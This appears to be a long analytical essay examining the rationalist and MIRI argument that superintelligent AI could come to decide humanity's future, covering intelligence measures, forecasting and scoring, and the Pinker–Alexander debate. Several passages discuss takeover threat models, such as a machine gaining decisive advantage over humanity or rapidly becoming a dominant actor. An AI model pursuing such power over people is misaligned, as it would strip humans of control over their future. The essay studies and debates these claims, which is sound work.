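# What rationalist reasoning about intelligence can and cannot tell us about the future of humanity

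## The argument that intelligence will decide the future

Since the 1960s, statisticians, philosophers and programmers have tried to forecast humanity's future from the nature of intelligence. They argue that people dominate the planet because they are cleverer than other animals, that machines could become cleverer than people, and that the machines' decisions would then shape the future more than ours. For most of that time, nobody could test much of this argument against a working system. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, and the argument was widely debated.

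The argument goes back to the statistician Irving John Good (1966). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and he opened the paper with the view that humanity's survival depended on building one early. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the idea in 1993 under the name "singularity" and predicted that it would arrive within thirty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and decision theory, helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to make the outcome a good one. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument at book length in *Superintelligence*.

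Much of the modern version of this argument comes from the rationalist community, a network of writers and readers that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers of Overcoming Bias from November 2006, and Yudkowsky launched LessWrong as a separate forum in February 2009. LessWrong's stated purpose, in its welcome to newcomers, is to improve human reasoning and decision-making. The same text describes people as more rational the more likely their reasoning is to lead them to accurate beliefs. The community has no sharp boundaries and overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

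Its members like to state beliefs as probabilities and revise them using Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. They also tend to reason from models, working out what a thing will do from how it works, where a historian might look up how similar things turned out. A well-known product of these habits is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In autumn 2026, the journalist Jesse Singal wrote in *Will AI Kill You?* that everyone in the tech world and neighbouring communities has a different p(doom).

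### The five claims

MIRI set out its premises in two short lists, MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) and MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). The lists overlap without matching. Between them they contain five claims that make up the core argument:

1. Intelligence is a general ability, and it comes in degrees.
2. Human beings are far from the upper limit of that ability.
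3. AI can help to improve AI.
4. Greater intelligence brings greater power over the world.
5. Intelligence does not guarantee goals that we would like.

MIRI uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve problems and achieve goals across diverse domains, and concedes that this is not a formal definition. Its main evidence for claim 1 is that people readily master subjects their ancestors never encountered, which would be odd if the mind were a bundle of tools that each evolved for one job. The rival view is that the mind is such a bundle, so computers will keep getting better at chess or driving without ever becoming generally capable. MIRI attributes versions of this view to Hanson, one of the community's founders.

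Claim 2 rests on physics and analogy. Brains are physical systems, and a computer can in principle reproduce what a physical system does if certain versions of the Church–Turing thesis (roughly, that computers can carry out any effective procedure) are true. MIRI adds that it would be surprising if evolution had produced perfect reasoners, much as it would be surprising if aeroplanes could not outfly birds. MIRI also thinks physics would allow a simulated human brain to run at thousands of times the normal speed.

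The third claim comes from Good, who argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than us at all such activities would also be better at designing machines. As worded above, the claim is modest, because it would hold even if AI sped up AI research only a little. MIRI makes a much stronger claim, that a sufficiently smart AI could use its improvements to make further ones, and reach very high levels of intelligence before it ran out of quick improvements. This would be an intelligence explosion, which means rapidly accelerating AI progress that comes from AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The core argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since claims 4 and 5 would still apply if human engineers took a century to build machines far cleverer than themselves. Claim 3 mainly affects how fast the change would happen and how much warning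 people would get.

The usual evidence for claim 4 is our own species. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* credits human dominance over other animals to intelligence rather than strength or speed. MIRI also points to wars between human groups, which the side with better technology has often won. It expects that a machine could gain a decisive advantage over humanity as a whole, but calls this the most uncertain item on its 2015 list.

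Claim 5 is called the orthogonality thesis. In MIRI's wording, the space of possible minds is large enough to contain powerful, competent agents with almost any set of preferences. MIRI's example is an agent that always picks the action that will lead to the most paperclips.

The conclusion is that once machines far more intelligent than humans exist, their goals will largely determine what happens to humanity. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so a good outcome depends on work people do before such machines exist. MIRI expects the outcome to be either extremely good or extremely bad.

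### Possibility, conditional and dated claims

Two people can accept all five claims and still disagree completely about the next thirty years, partly because people draw three kinds of forecast from the argument, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

"X can happen" is a possibility claim. The orthogonality thesis is one, and a single sound design for an intelligent agent with strange goals would establish much of it. "If A, then X" is a conditional claim, such as MIRI's claim that if we create highly intelligent AI systems, their decisions will shape the future. "X will probably happen by year Y" is a dated claim, such as MIRI's claim that machine intelligence equal to a human's would likely arrive within a century, barring catastrophe.

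Saying that something is possible means only that its probability is not zero, which can be a weak claim. For the simulated brain, if the physics is right, no law of nature forbids minds that run a thousand times faster than ours, but we still do not know what such a mind would cost, whether anyone would pay for it, or in which century it would be built. A conditional claim is limited in a different way, because it assumes that its condition holds. An astronomer can be certain that a comet ten kilometres across would wreck civilisation if it hit us without knowing whether one is on its way.

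A forecaster who wants a date has to supply the missing half. Suppose that X cannot happen without A. Then

P(X by year Y) = P(A by year Y) × P(X by year Y, given A by year Y).

Someone who is 90% sure of the second factor but gives A only a 10% chance by 2040 is committed to a 9% chance of X by 2040. More arguments for the conditional could raise that figure to 10% at most, and only evidence about A could raise it further.

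Anything that will probably happen by 2050 must be possible, but showing that something is possible does not show that it is probable. Evidence of possibility can still inform a forecast. Someone who half suspected that brains do something no computer can copy should raise their probability of human-level AI on learning otherwise, though they would need another source for how to spread that probability over the years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this point to argue against the intelligence explosion. He holds that very fast, sustained growth in machine intelligence does not become credible just because it is physically possible or because our evidence fails to rule it out. In his view, the claim starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence to overcome it. A defender might reply that the probability does not start so low, but proofs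 of possibility would not settle that dispute about the world.

These kinds of claim are easily confused in ordinary prose. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote that humans may create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion may follow shortly afterwards. The sentence includes a date, but "may" makes it a possibility claim, so a century without human-level AI would not refute it. The step between MIRI's two lists is bigger. In 2013 MIRI asserted that clever agents with alien goals could exist, and in 2015 it asserted that highly intelligent AI will not be beneficial by default, which is a prediction about the systems people would build. Getting from the first claim to the second requires a further premise about how AI systems acquire their goals. MIRI offers such premises, and they need their own defence.

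None of the five claims contains a date, so anyone who puts a year on the conclusion is relying on other evidence, such as a trend in computing power or a survey of researchers.

### What the dates refer to

A dated claim also needs an X that people could recognise when it came, and three terms do most of this work.

One of many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND, largely drafted by language models and checked by the researchers. Its preferred definition is systems that do most economically valuable work at or above the human level, but it lists several others then in use. Some compare the machine with a typical worker and some with the best professional in each field,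 which is a much higher bar. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecast of AGI therefore means little without its author's definition.

Transformative AI is AI of any design whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and note that forecasters often quantify it, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A collection of narrow systems could meet the definition even if none of them were general.

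A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. "Far" is vague, and Singal is right that "superintelligence" has no precise definition. Thorstad quotes one of the most ambitious versions, in which the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

These can arrive at very different times. A company might have AGI in its laboratory for years before it has a visible effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The distinction also matters for the core argument, because its conclusion is about superintelligence, while the dates people quote are mostly for AGI or something close to it. The argument needs claims 2 and 3 to get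 from AGI to superintelligence.

### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

Rationalists attach credences to their claims about what will happen by a given date. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Anyone can announce a credence of 0.7, so it helps to know whose credences deserve trust.

One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is a property of a whole record, not of any single forecast. It is also not enough to make forecasts useful. Where rain falls on 30% of days, a man who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

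The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. In its simplest form it is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome,

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Forecasters average it over all their forecasts, and lower is better. Say that Ann gives an event 90%, Ben gives it 60%, and it happens. Ann scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Had it not happened, Ann would have scored 0.81 and Ben 0.36, so her confidence would have cost her dearly.

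Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If Ben believes 60% and says so, his expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If he copies Ann's 90% instead, it is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse.

Suppose Ben is right that the chance is 60%. Ann still has a 60% chance of beating him on a single event, because the event will probably happen and she gave it a higher probability. One event therefore can't show who the better forecaster is, but over a few hundred similar events her average score would approach 0.33 and his 0.24, making it clear that Ben is better.

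Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can yet have a track record of predicting AGI, because AGI as they define it has not happened. They add that most older predictions were informal and had vague targets, which makes them hard to score. A forecast for 2060 cannot be scored until then unless the event happens sooner, and nobody would be left to score a forecast of human extinction if it came true. Forecasters can build track records on nearer questions, such as whether an AI system will reach a certain score on a certain test by December, and some have done so and are well calibrated. But Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

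The usual way of testing forecasters is therefore mostly unavailable for the conclusion of the core argument. People have to judge the reasoning itself, along with any indirect evidence for or against each claim. How reliable is such reasoning? And does each of the five claims support the conclusion that machines could come to decide humanity's future, that they would if people built them, or that they probably will by some particular year?

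## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can be extrapolated

The first two claims of the core argument suggest that intelligence is a single scale, with mice near the bottom, people higher up, and machines rising towards us with plenty of room to keep rising. Critics have long objected that intelligence is a collection of different abilities, and that a mind can have a lot of one and very little of another. If so, "smarter than human" may have no clear meaning, and nobody can forecast superintelligence by extending a line through past AI systems.

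Whether the objection works depends partly on what "intelligence" means. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, recounts that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions, and that in 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring settled for defining intelligence as whatever the tests test. Four notions of intelligence matter most here because each comes with a way to measure it.

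### Four measures

Psychologists measure differences between people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and later psychologists found the same pattern in IQ tests. People with large vocabularies are also, on average, better at rotating shapes in their heads and at repeating digits backwards. The simplest model of the pattern has a single common factor, which Spearman called g:

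z_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij

Here z_ij is the score of person i on test j, in standard deviations from the average, and g_i is the person's level of the common factor. The loading λ_j is how strongly test j depends on that factor, and e_ij is the remainder. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. In a broad set of tests, g usually accounts for somewhat less than half of the variation between people.

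Since g describes variation within a group, an ability that everyone in the group has equally adds nothing to it, however useful the ability is. A strong g also doesn't prove that the brain has one general ability. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that if each test drew on a large random sample of small, independent abilities, the overlaps between the samples would produce a common factor on their own. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that g is real but compares it to horsepower, a meaningful number for a car that does not explain how the car moves. He made the comparison in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

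Yudkowsky proposed a measure in 2008 that doesn't need a population. He called it optimization power, and it captures how far a process steers the world towards outcomes it prefers:

optimization power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

On Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, an outcome among the best one in a million scores about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The score depends on how one counts the possible outcomes and whose preferences rank them, and a high score doesn't require much thought. A robot arm that turns twenty coins heads up achieves 20 bits, about as many as an engineer who finds a one-in-a-million bridge design. Yudkowsky therefore reserved the word "intelligence" for optimization that uses resources efficiently and works across many domains.

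Legg and Hutter tried to capture that breadth in a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. Each μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after every action. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that no agent can collect more than 1 in total. V_μ^π is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Υ is the agent's score, the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments in E.

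Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter set by picking a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. A different machine changes each K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large, and an extra 100 bits divides an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived reference machine can put almost any computable agent near the top or bottom of the scale, and they concluded that the measure is subjective.

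In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system scores higher the more skill it gains on tasks unlike those it has seen, and lower the more built-in knowledge and experience it needs to do so. Pinker complains that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on half a trillion words, which he puts at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak fairly well after three years. By Chollet's standard, a toddler is far more intelligent than GPT-3 at learning language, even if GPT-3 writes better essays.

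Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had enormous optimization power on a chessboard. Its Legg–Hutter score would be close to zero, since chess is one environment among infinitely many. By Chollet's standard it had hardly any intelligence, because its engineers supplied the skill and it could not learn another. It has no g without a set of tests and a population to compare it with. A trend in one of these quantities is therefore not necessarily a trend in the others.

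### No free lunch

Some critics of general intelligence think that mathematics has already settled the matter. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem about search, where an algorithm tries one candidate solution after another and records how good each is. Let f be a problem, meaning an assignment of a value to every candidate, and let d be the list of values found after m tries without repeats. Then for any two algorithms a and b,

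Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b),

where the sum runs over every possible f. Averaged over all possible problems, no method of search beats any other, and clever methods do no better than trying candidates at random. Wolpert proved similar results for learning from data.

Suppose an observer sees the digits 0, 0, 0 and has to guess whether a 0 or a 1 comes next. The two possible four-digit strings are 0000 and 0001. If every string counts equally, expecting the pattern to continue works no better than expecting it to break.

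The no-free-lunch theorem shows that all systems perform equally well when averaged over every conceivable problem, so no system can outperform all others on every problem. But this average gives every problem equal weight, and almost all of them are patternless. For example, fewer than one in a thousand long strings of 0s and 1s can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Our world looks far more regular than a random draw from that collection. Objects persist, the seasons return, and the same causes tend to have the same effects, so a learner that expects regularity can do well at a huge range of tasks. The theorem also applies to people. Averaged over all possible problems, a physicist does no better than a goldfish, but people have still been able to solve the problems involved in reaching the Moon.

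The theorem shows that every learner relies on assumptions about the kind of problem it faces, and will do badly where those assumptions are wrong. A specialist built on the right assumptions may also beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. A machine could still be better than people across the problems that actually come up.

### Smarter at what?

The more serious objection is that intelligence, in the world as it is, is not one quantity. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave a popular version of this argument in 2017. He pointed out that a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which a person could not, and that a pocket calculator multiplies better than any mathematician. He concluded that minds differ along many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, by the philosopher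 Devin Sanchez Curry, makes a similar point about people. Curry borrows a list from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle of qualities an intelligent person might have, such as being witty, prudent, observant or methodical. A person can have some of these qualities without the others, and Curry notes that IQ tests miss most of them.

Suppose system A scores 9 on one ability and 2 on another, while system B scores 3 and 7. If both abilities count equally, A averages 5.5 and B averages 5. If the second ability gets 60% of the weight, A falls to 4.8 and B rises to 5.4. Which system is smarter depends on the weights, and nothing about the systems determines what the weights should be. But a third system, C, that scores 10 and 8 beats both under any weights. So Kelly's objection, though strong when each system is better at something, has no force when one system is better at everything.

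In his 2022 debate with Aaronson, Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He said that most descriptions of AGI are either mystical or circular, defining it as being smarter in every way without explaining "smarter". He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment." He reasoned that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, since a basketball play that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He expected AI to produce better and better gadgets, but not superintelligence.

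Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition either, and offered an example instead: an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If it were joined by equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen, and they all worked with thousands of copies of themselves, they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. Aaronson thought almost anyone would call this superintelligence, so whether we can build it is a question for engineers.

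Pinker replied to Aaronson's example of a sped-up Einstein that in many areas Einstein was not exceptional. In the early 1950s, Einstein proposed a world government to prevent war, and Pinker said a machine that produced such advice in seconds would not strike many people as superintelligent. Pinker also argued that the space of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching it a thousand times faster hardly helps, and that experiments would hold the machine back anyway. Aaronson answered the point about search by saying that his example started with Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that space and then added the speed.

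I think Aaronson wins this exchange because he defended only a claim about what is possible. His example doesn't depend on ranking Einstein and Austen on a common scale. Whatever Einstein's views on world government were, a large society of fast specialists could outthink us in every field where it had a specialist. The example doesn't show whether AI is heading in that direction, and Aaronson said he did not know.

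Pinker's definition is also more compatible with general intelligence than he allows. Legg and Hutter start from almost the same idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and get a single number by adding up an agent's performance across those environments. To conclude that intelligence is only a collection of gadgets, Pinker needs a further premise that researchers can test: that skill at some goals and environments doesn't carry over to others.

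### Alexander's reply

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is one of the rationalist community's best-known authors. Pinker declined the debate and responded with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). In it, he complained that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals through dull and clever people to an omniscient AI. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly.

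Alexander replied that his argument needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model in the series will be more intelligent than humans. He added that Pinker had doubted at several earlier stages that language models would improve much further.

Alexander also argued that most words are vague at the margin but still perfectly usable in extreme cases. A cruise ship, for example, is bigger than a person. He cited *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 satire by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proves" that no machine could ever be larger than a person because size is not a single quantity. According to the satire, it is naive to call one thing "bigger" than another, since a snake is long but low, and some people are tall and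 thin while others are short and fat.

The satire is a good reply to the claim that "smarter than human" could never mean anything. A cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any of its passengers, so like system C it ranks higher under any weights. But the joke relies on our having seen cruise ships. People disagree about whether future AI will exceed us in every dimension, as a ship does, or only in some, as a snake does.

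Alexander's series of GPTs doesn't settle whether AI will surpass humans, because a series can keep rising without ever reaching a given level. The numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never reach 1. Alexander concedes that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, such as just below human level. That is a fair reply to a critic who is sure that AI will stop short of human level. It doesn't show that AI will pass that level, because if we don't know where the ceiling is, it could still be below us.

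Pinker answered in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In a satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Hollis Robbins gave Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir, and asked of Alexander's superhuman machine, "Smarter at what?" Alexander's best answer would be "nearly everything anyone has tested", and some evidence supports this.

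### The evidence for a common factor

Alexander begins with animals, citing studies of rats, primates and birds that he says all confirm a general factor of cognition, perhaps one as basic as the number of neurons. The research is more mixed. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) compared primate species by how often scientists had reported them innovating, using tools or learning from one another, and found that these rates rise together. Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 36 species of mammals and birds, but only on two tasks that measure self-control. When Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) pooled 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities, the average was 0.185, which they considered weak support for general intelligence.

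The case is stronger for AI. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of dozens of public language models on standard benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then does the same for the variation that remains. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variation. That figure is for all the benchmarks together, although Alexander reports it as 80% of the variance on any benchmark, and the component can account for much less of the variation on a particular one. The researchers also used a few of these components to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks. The predictions were good, which is better evidence than a pattern found after the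 fact.

Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) examined 29 language models on 27 tasks and needed three factors rather than one to explain the differences in performance. They identified these as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, takes a different approach. Few models have taken all the same tests, since old models never sat the new exams and developers rarely bother to run new models on the old ones. Epoch links the tests through the models that they share. It assumes that

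expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Epoch then looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α_b is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one 20 points above it about 88%.

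Epoch set the units of its index by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale, and in September 2026 Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167. Alexander cites the index as evidence that AI systems have something like an IQ. But Epoch designed the index to give each model a single number, so its existence can't show that one number is enough. The relevant evidence is how well that number fits the data. Greg Burnham of Epoch found in 2025 that a second pattern remained after accounting for general capability. It mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from other models, because Claude models were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

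A common factor in AI may also come from comparing models that differ in size and training. If children aged three to eighteen took a vocabulary test, did a jigsaw puzzle and ran a race, their results would correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three. Among eighteen-year-olds alone, the link between running and vocabulary would mostly disappear. A sample that mixes small old models with large new ones is similar. Developers have increased computing power and data while improving their methods, which raises scores on almost every test. Alexander himself thinks that AI intelligence is largely a function of model size and training data. Even if the common factor reflects nothing more than this, it would be useful to know that more training helps with nearly everything.

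### The uneven profile

Even when test scores share a strong common factor, a model can do unexpectedly well or badly on particular tests. If the factor explains 80% of the variance on a typical test, the unexplained part has a standard deviation √0.2, or about 0.45, times that of the scores. Two models with the same general capability can therefore easily differ by half a standard deviation on a given test.

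The gaps between AI and people are larger still. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts published in February 2026, described AI capabilities as "jagged". Leading systems could solve olympiad mathematics problems but had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from simple mistakes during long tasks. Individual gaps like these tend to close, so they are poor evidence of a permanent limit. GPT-3 could not reliably work out that two trophies and one more make three, but by autumn 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids.

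Alexander accepts that AI is now better than us at some things and worse at others, but he expects that if it keeps improving, it will eventually overtake us even at its weakest subjects. That would follow if each ability kept improving and none levelled off below ours. A rising average can't guarantee this. An index can rise for years because of gains in mathematics and programming while some other skill barely improves, and it omits any skill that has no benchmark.

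### What a common factor lets us predict

The common factor justifies ranking one AI model as more capable than another when it scores higher on nearly every test. It also justifies expecting broad gains. If the next model has a much higher index, it will probably do better even on tests its developers never had in mind, just as a pupil who is good at seven subjects is likely to be good at an eighth. Pinker's picture of separate gadgets would have led us to expect much narrower gains than researchers have found.

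These factors don't by themselves place a future system on a human scale, because researchers fitted them only to AI systems. Abilities that vary together in people need not do so in machines. A person who knows the law well can normally also remember last week's meeting or notice that a client is upset, but a language model can know the law well without being able to do either.

A widely quoted scale comparing AI to humans treats intelligence as one quantity. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and argued that AGI by 2027 required only that straight-line trends continue. *Notes from the Circus* objects that school grades work as a measure only if the distance from preschool to high school lies along one dimension. GPT-4 was trained on far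 more text than any high schooler has read, but it can't load a dishwasher, which most high schoolers can do. AI also won't pass human level at everything on a single date. Machines passed us at arithmetic in the 1940s and at chess in 1997, and if they pass us at other things, they will do so at different times.

We also cannot infer what a system can do from its score. Suppose that an AI of 2030 scores 200 on Epoch's index. The formula would predict results near 100% on every benchmark that is now moderately hard, which we could have guessed, but we would still not know whether the AI could run a company or design a working fusion reactor. Its score would not mean that it was twice as capable as a system that scored 100, because Epoch could have set its two reference models at 0 and 1 instead, which would change the ratio. Differences between scores are somewhat more meaningful than ratios,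 but they depend on the S-shaped curve, and another curve might fit the data about as well while changing which gain looks larger. Notes from the Circus raises the same problem with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the value of "linearly increasing intelligence", since that phrase only means something if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence.

Claim 1 of the core argument therefore holds in a modest form. AI systems differ in something broad enough to call general ability, though nobody has shown that it is the same quantity that separates people from mice. This is enough for the rest of the argument. To decide humanity's future, machines would need to be much better than us at the particular things that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, but not at everything. The argument also doesn't depend on knowing where they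 fall on a universal scale of intelligence.

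## How far intelligence can exceed ours, and what it could achieve

Claim 2 of the core argument is that humans are far below the upper limit of intelligence, and claim 4 is that greater intelligence brings greater power. If we were already near the limit, machines could not become much more intelligent than us, and if extra intelligence added little power, it would hardly matter whether they did. Critics of both claims often start from the fact that the universe limits what any mind can work out, but those limits could still be far above us.

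### Room above the human brain

Several constraints on the human brain have nothing to do with how useful intelligence is. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, lists some of them: a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, brain tissue needs a lot of energy, and wiring takes up a growing share of a brain's volume as it gains neurons. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, while a signal in a cable covers that distance in under a microsecond. A data centre can be much larger than a brain, and its owner can keep adding machines and power. Sotala sees no obvious reason why extra intelligence should stop being useful at the limit set by human anatomy.

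Copying may matter even more than size or speed. A physicist takes about 25 years to raise and educate and can't be duplicated, whereas a company that has trained one good AI model can run it on every suitable computer it owns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run each year, while the computing power for running them grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4%. The trends could stop, and a thousand copies of a mediocre mathematician are not equivalent to one great mathematician. But a large firm or a university can do things that none of its members could do alone, so an AI workforce could surpass us even if no single member were far above human level.

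Sotala also draws on psychological research to argue that human expertise consists mostly of good mental representations. A firefighter uses them to recognize the kind of fire, predict what it will do next and know what usually works. People build these representations through practice with feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get fast, clear feedback and become very good. Stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists often don't get such feedback, and may be little better than novices even after years of experience.

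When no familiar pattern fits, experts imagine how events might unfold. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people can usually handle only about three causes and six steps in such a mental simulation, and he suspected that working memory was the limit. Computer models already handle thousands of variables. Sotala warns that adding memory chips to a simulated brain wouldn't be enough and that its software would have to improve too, because working memory seems to depend on how well the brain picks out what is relevant.

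His best evidence that people fall short of what is achievable comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Most of its questions concerned world politics over the following months. The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.5. After the first year, the best participants scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the best had reached 0.07. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects, but they were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

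Differences in ability also matter at the top of the human range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed thousands of exceptionally able Americans for decades. Among participants in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter later held patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a group selected for ability found in one in 10,000 people, 19% did. Within the top 1%, the highest quarter were also about seven times as likely as the lowest to get tenure at a leading American university.

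Some of that gap probably reflects ambition and better schools, and studies of people can't show what happens beyond the human range. Still, if returns to intelligence ran out near the human level, we would expect them to diminish among the smartest people, and they don't. Sotala goes further and finds it plausible that an AI could become a dominant actor within days or weeks, because he found no lower bound on the time required. This supports only the very weak claim that so fast a rise hasn't been ruled out.

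### The argument from evolution

Another argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in the 1970s and compared intelligence to flight, which birds and bats had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. David Chalmers later gave a more formal version of the argument.

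*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two forms of this argument. One proposes that engineers use brute force to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the nervous systems in our evolutionary past within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, when the fastest supercomputer of the day managed 10¹⁶. A century of progress at the usual rate would not have closed the gap. Engineers could skip much of the evolution that did not contribute to intelligence, such as that of immune systems, but nobody knew whether this would save 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

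The other form claims only that if blind evolution could find a design for intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard. This assumes that evolution didn't just get lucky. Suppose that intelligence arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In a large enough universe it would still arise somewhere, and the intelligent beings there would look back on a history in which evolution succeeded, just as they would if intelligence arose on most such planets. So we seem unable to tell which case is true from the bare fact that evolution produced us. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

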